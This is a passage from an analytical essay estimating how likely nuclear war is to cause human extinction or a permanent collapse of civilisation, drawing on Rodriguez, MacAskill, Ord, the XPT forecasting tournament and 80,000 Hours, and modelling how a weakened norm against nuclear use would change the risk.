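Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out. She estimates that a population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity. If the 800 million survivors formed 800 groups of a million, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of ten million, it would be 45 per cent, but it is hard to see why a group that large would almost certainly die out.

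Rodriguez's estimates are weakest in assuming that each group of survivors would live or die independently of the others. If there were a 1 per cent chance of a disease or a second war that killed every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 1 per cent however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that shared dangers would raise her estimates. She worries most about a case in which all the survivors live in one small region, where a single disaster could kill them. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than survival only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left. She calls her work a first step and reports spending only two or three hours on some of the main questions, including farming in a nuclear winter.

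Even scientists who expect severe nuclear winters think extinction is unlikely. Luke Oman, who worked with Alan Robock on a 2007 study of a war that produced 150 million tonnes of soot, put the chance of such a war killing everyone at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Scouras, in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says it is careless to call nuclear war an existential risk. That criticism is reasonable as far as extinction from present arsenals is concerned, but a permanent collapse of civilisation is harder to rule out.

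### Whether the survivors would rebuild

The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on her research, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even from enormous losses. If 99 per cent of people died, about 80 million would remain, more than were alive when people built the first cities. The survivors would also have advantages that the first city builders lacked, such as high-yielding crops, libraries, tools and scrap metal already smelted from ore. They would know that electricity and vaccines were possible, and roughly how they worked.

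One of MacAskill's main worries is that survivors might lack the fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal. Survivors might find the rest too deep to reach without the machines that coal once helped to build. They could use charcoal, water power and the coal left in large open-cast mines, but no society has yet industrialised without fossil fuels. A shortage of fuel seems more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent it, since survivors could take thousands of years to rebuild.

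History offers only limited reassurance that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war. A Happier World points out that no known collapse has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived, and western Europeans later recovered much ancient learning from Greek and Arabic texts. After a global collapse, there might be no functioning society left to learn from or trade with.

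Survivors could also fight further wars, perhaps with weapons left over from the first. If they recovered, they could eventually build nuclear weapons again. Even a 99 per cent chance of recovering from each war would leave nearly a 10 per cent chance of failing to recover at least once in ten wars.

Survivors might also recover their technology without recovering good government. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argued that the greatest existential danger may be a lasting change for the worse after a collapse. Peaceful transfers of power and protection for minorities depend on habits and institutions that developed partly by chance, and survivors might not develop them again. However, a bad government would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted indefinitely, which 80,000 Hours considers very unlikely. It also thinks that the effect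 of a nuclear war on people's values is very hard to predict.

### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 experts and superforecasters about several such risks. From June to October 2022 they worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the results. The tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction.

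| Group | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| General existential-risk experts (14 or 15) | 7.24% | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Public (478 graduates) | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The figures are medians, so the last column shows only roughly how likely each group thought it was that a war killing at least a tenth of humanity would kill nearly everyone. The nuclear experts' estimate for a catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic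 winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

With only 13 nuclear experts, the result also depends on how one combines their answers. 80,000 Hours uses the geometric mean of the odds, which takes account of every answer, and gets 0.08 per cent for the experts and 0.03 per cent for the superforecasters. By this measure, the gap between the groups is less than threefold.

80,000 Hours estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000, because it thinks most published figures overstate the danger from nuclear winter. The other estimates it lists vary widely. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, gave a figure in 2018 that implies a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Vasco Grilo's 2024 estimate for extinction is about 6 in a trillion a year. That figure is hard to defend, since the chance of a serious mistake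 in the calculation must be far larger.

Ord reached his figure even though he says there is no known way for an all-out war with present arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilisation permanently. He has said he assumed that a collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90 per cent chance of recovery, so extinction and permanent collapse would each contribute roughly 1 in 2,000. The estimate also covers a whole century, in which arsenals could grow. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord concluded that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, citing the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for work on arms control.

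Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer "MichaelA" finds even this range surprisingly precise for such a subject, which seems a fair criticism. The published estimates are useful mainly for showing that most people who study the question think a permanent end to civilisation is much less likely than a terrible war.

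### How a war could raise other dangers

A nuclear war could contribute to a later catastrophe without directly causing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Its example is a war between great powers, which might lead governments to develop new and more dangerous weapons. Fear of such a war could have the same effect even if none broke out.

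A commenter on another forum post, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. A war could end international cooperation, or release biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. Survivors of a nuclear winter would also be poorly equipped to handle a pandemic.

The indirect effects of nuclear war on existential risk could be larger than the direct ones. Ord put the total existential risk from all causes over a century at about 1 in 6. If a very large nuclear war raised that total by a tenth, it would add about 1.7 percentage points. With a 21 per cent chance of such a war in the century, the expected increase would be about 0.35 points. That is more than three times Ord's figure for nuclear war itself, which he has said leaves out such effects.

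The increase of a tenth is an invented figure, however, and the true effect could be negative. 80,000 Hours notes that survivors might become more careful, and that slower technological progress could give them more time to deal with new threats. A war that left most countries intact but hostile seems more likely to increase other dangers than to reduce them, because governments would have the means and the motive to build new weapons.

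### How much weaker restraint would matter

The experts surveyed in 2024 gave a median forecast equivalent to a 0.24 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people. If 1 per cent of such wars were existential, the existential risk would be 0.0024 per cent a year, or about 0.24 per cent over a century. If the norm of non-use or deterrence weakened enough to double the yearly chance of war, the existential risk over a century would rise to about 0.48 per cent.

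The assumed 1 per cent matters just as much, and there is less evidence for it. The table shows the existential risk over a century under different assumptions. Its first column of results uses the superforecasters' lower estimate of the yearly chance of war.

| Share of very large wars that are existential | War risk 0.05% a year | War risk 0.24% a year | War risk 0.48% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
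| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.0024% | 0.0048% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.024% | 0.048% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.7% |

If the chance of war is 0.24 per cent a year, 80,000 Hours' estimate implies that about 0.04 per cent of such wars would end civilisation for good, Ord's implies 0.4 per cent, and the tournament's nuclear experts' implies about 3 per cent. The highest figure is about seventy times the lowest, whereas most estimates of the yearly chance of a very large war differ by a factor of about ten. Better evidence about soot, food and recovery would therefore improve estimates of the existential risk more than another survey about the chance of war would.

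If a weaker norm doubled the chance that leaders would deliberately use nuclear weapons, the total chance of nuclear war might less than double. If half the risk came from false alarms and other mistakes that the norm does little to prevent, doubling the other half would raise the total from 0.24 to 0.36 per cent a year. But a weaker norm could also make wars larger. If governments built more weapons and aimed more of them at cities, both the chance of war and the share of wars that were existential could rise, and doubling both would quadruple the existential risk.

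The share of nuclear wars that would end civilisation for good hardly matters to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today. Doubling the annual risk of a very large war from 0.24 to 0.48 per cent raises the chance of one within a century from 21 to 38 per cent, whether or not civilisation would recover.

### What one limited use would do to the norm

A single low-yield weapon exploded over a battlefield would not threaten civilisation directly, and it might kill fewer people than many conventional battles have. Its effect on later decisions could matter much more. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could end the taboo on nuclear use or lead to a stronger push for disarmament.

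In the hopeful case, a nuclear war would horrify people. Few people alive remember Hiroshima, and pictures of burned survivors might do more to revive the norm against nuclear use than decades of argument.

The pessimistic case is that other governments would see that nuclear use worked. If a state stopped an enemy's advance with one weapon, kept the territory it wanted and returned to normal trade within a few years, leaders in a similar position would have less reason to hold back. Nuclear use would also end the long record of non-use that Schelling valued. A small explosion that killed only soldiers might be especially harmful to the norm, because it would seem to confirm Dulles's argument that some nuclear weapons are like any other weapon.

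The history of chemical weapons supports both cases. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of such weapons. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and kept using it until the war ended in 1988, including against Iraqi Kurds. Governments then agreed a much stronger ban in 1993. Revulsion strengthened the norm in the long run, but Iraq had already learned that it could use gas with little punishment.

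The response would therefore probably matter more than the explosion. The punishment would have to outweigh what the attacker had gained, without starting a larger war. American officials faced this problem in 2022 when they planned for possible Russian nuclear use. Condemnation by the attacker's own partners would help because it would increase the punishment without adding to the fighting.

If one limited nuclear attack doubled the yearly risk of a very large war from 0.24 to 0.48 per cent for fifty years, it would add about 10 percentage points to the chance of such a war in that time. A 10 per cent chance of at least 10 million deaths means at least a million expected deaths, probably far more than the attack itself would cause. If horror at the attack instead halved the yearly risk, the chance of a very large war would fall by between 5 and 6 percentage points. Nobody knows which is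 more likely, but an increase in risk would be more plausible if the attacker gained clear benefits and received little punishment.

### Constant risk over centuries

The table shows how the same yearly risks, 0.24 per cent for a very large war and 0.0024 per cent for an existential one, add up if they never change, even after a war.

| Years | At least one very large war | Existential catastrophe |
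|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 0.24% |
| 500 | 70% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 21% |

In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) points out that if humanity had a 1 per cent chance of wiping itself out each year, it would last about a century on average, even though life could continue for billions of years. Most estimates of the yearly risk are far below 1 per cent, but any constant risk would eventually lead to extinction.

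The risk from nuclear weapons need not stay constant. Tegmark compares the world's arsenals to a machine with two knobs, one for its explosive power and one for the chance that it goes off in a given year. People have already turned down the first by cutting the huge arsenals of the 1980s. According to Tegmark, both Reagan and Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter had contributed to the first deep cuts.

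The value of reducing existential risk depends greatly on how long the reduction lasts. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version, civilisation faces the same risk, r, in every century and can expect to survive (1 − r)/r centuries on average. Removing the risk for this century alone raises the average to 1/r, a gain of exactly one century whether r is large or small. High risk in later centuries would soon undo the benefit of surviving this one.

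A lasting reduction in risk is worth much more than a temporary one. At a constant risk of 0.24 per cent a century, the average time before nuclear war ended civilisation would be about 416 centuries, and permanently halving the risk would double it. If the risk halved every century, the total risk over all future time would stay below 0.5 per cent.
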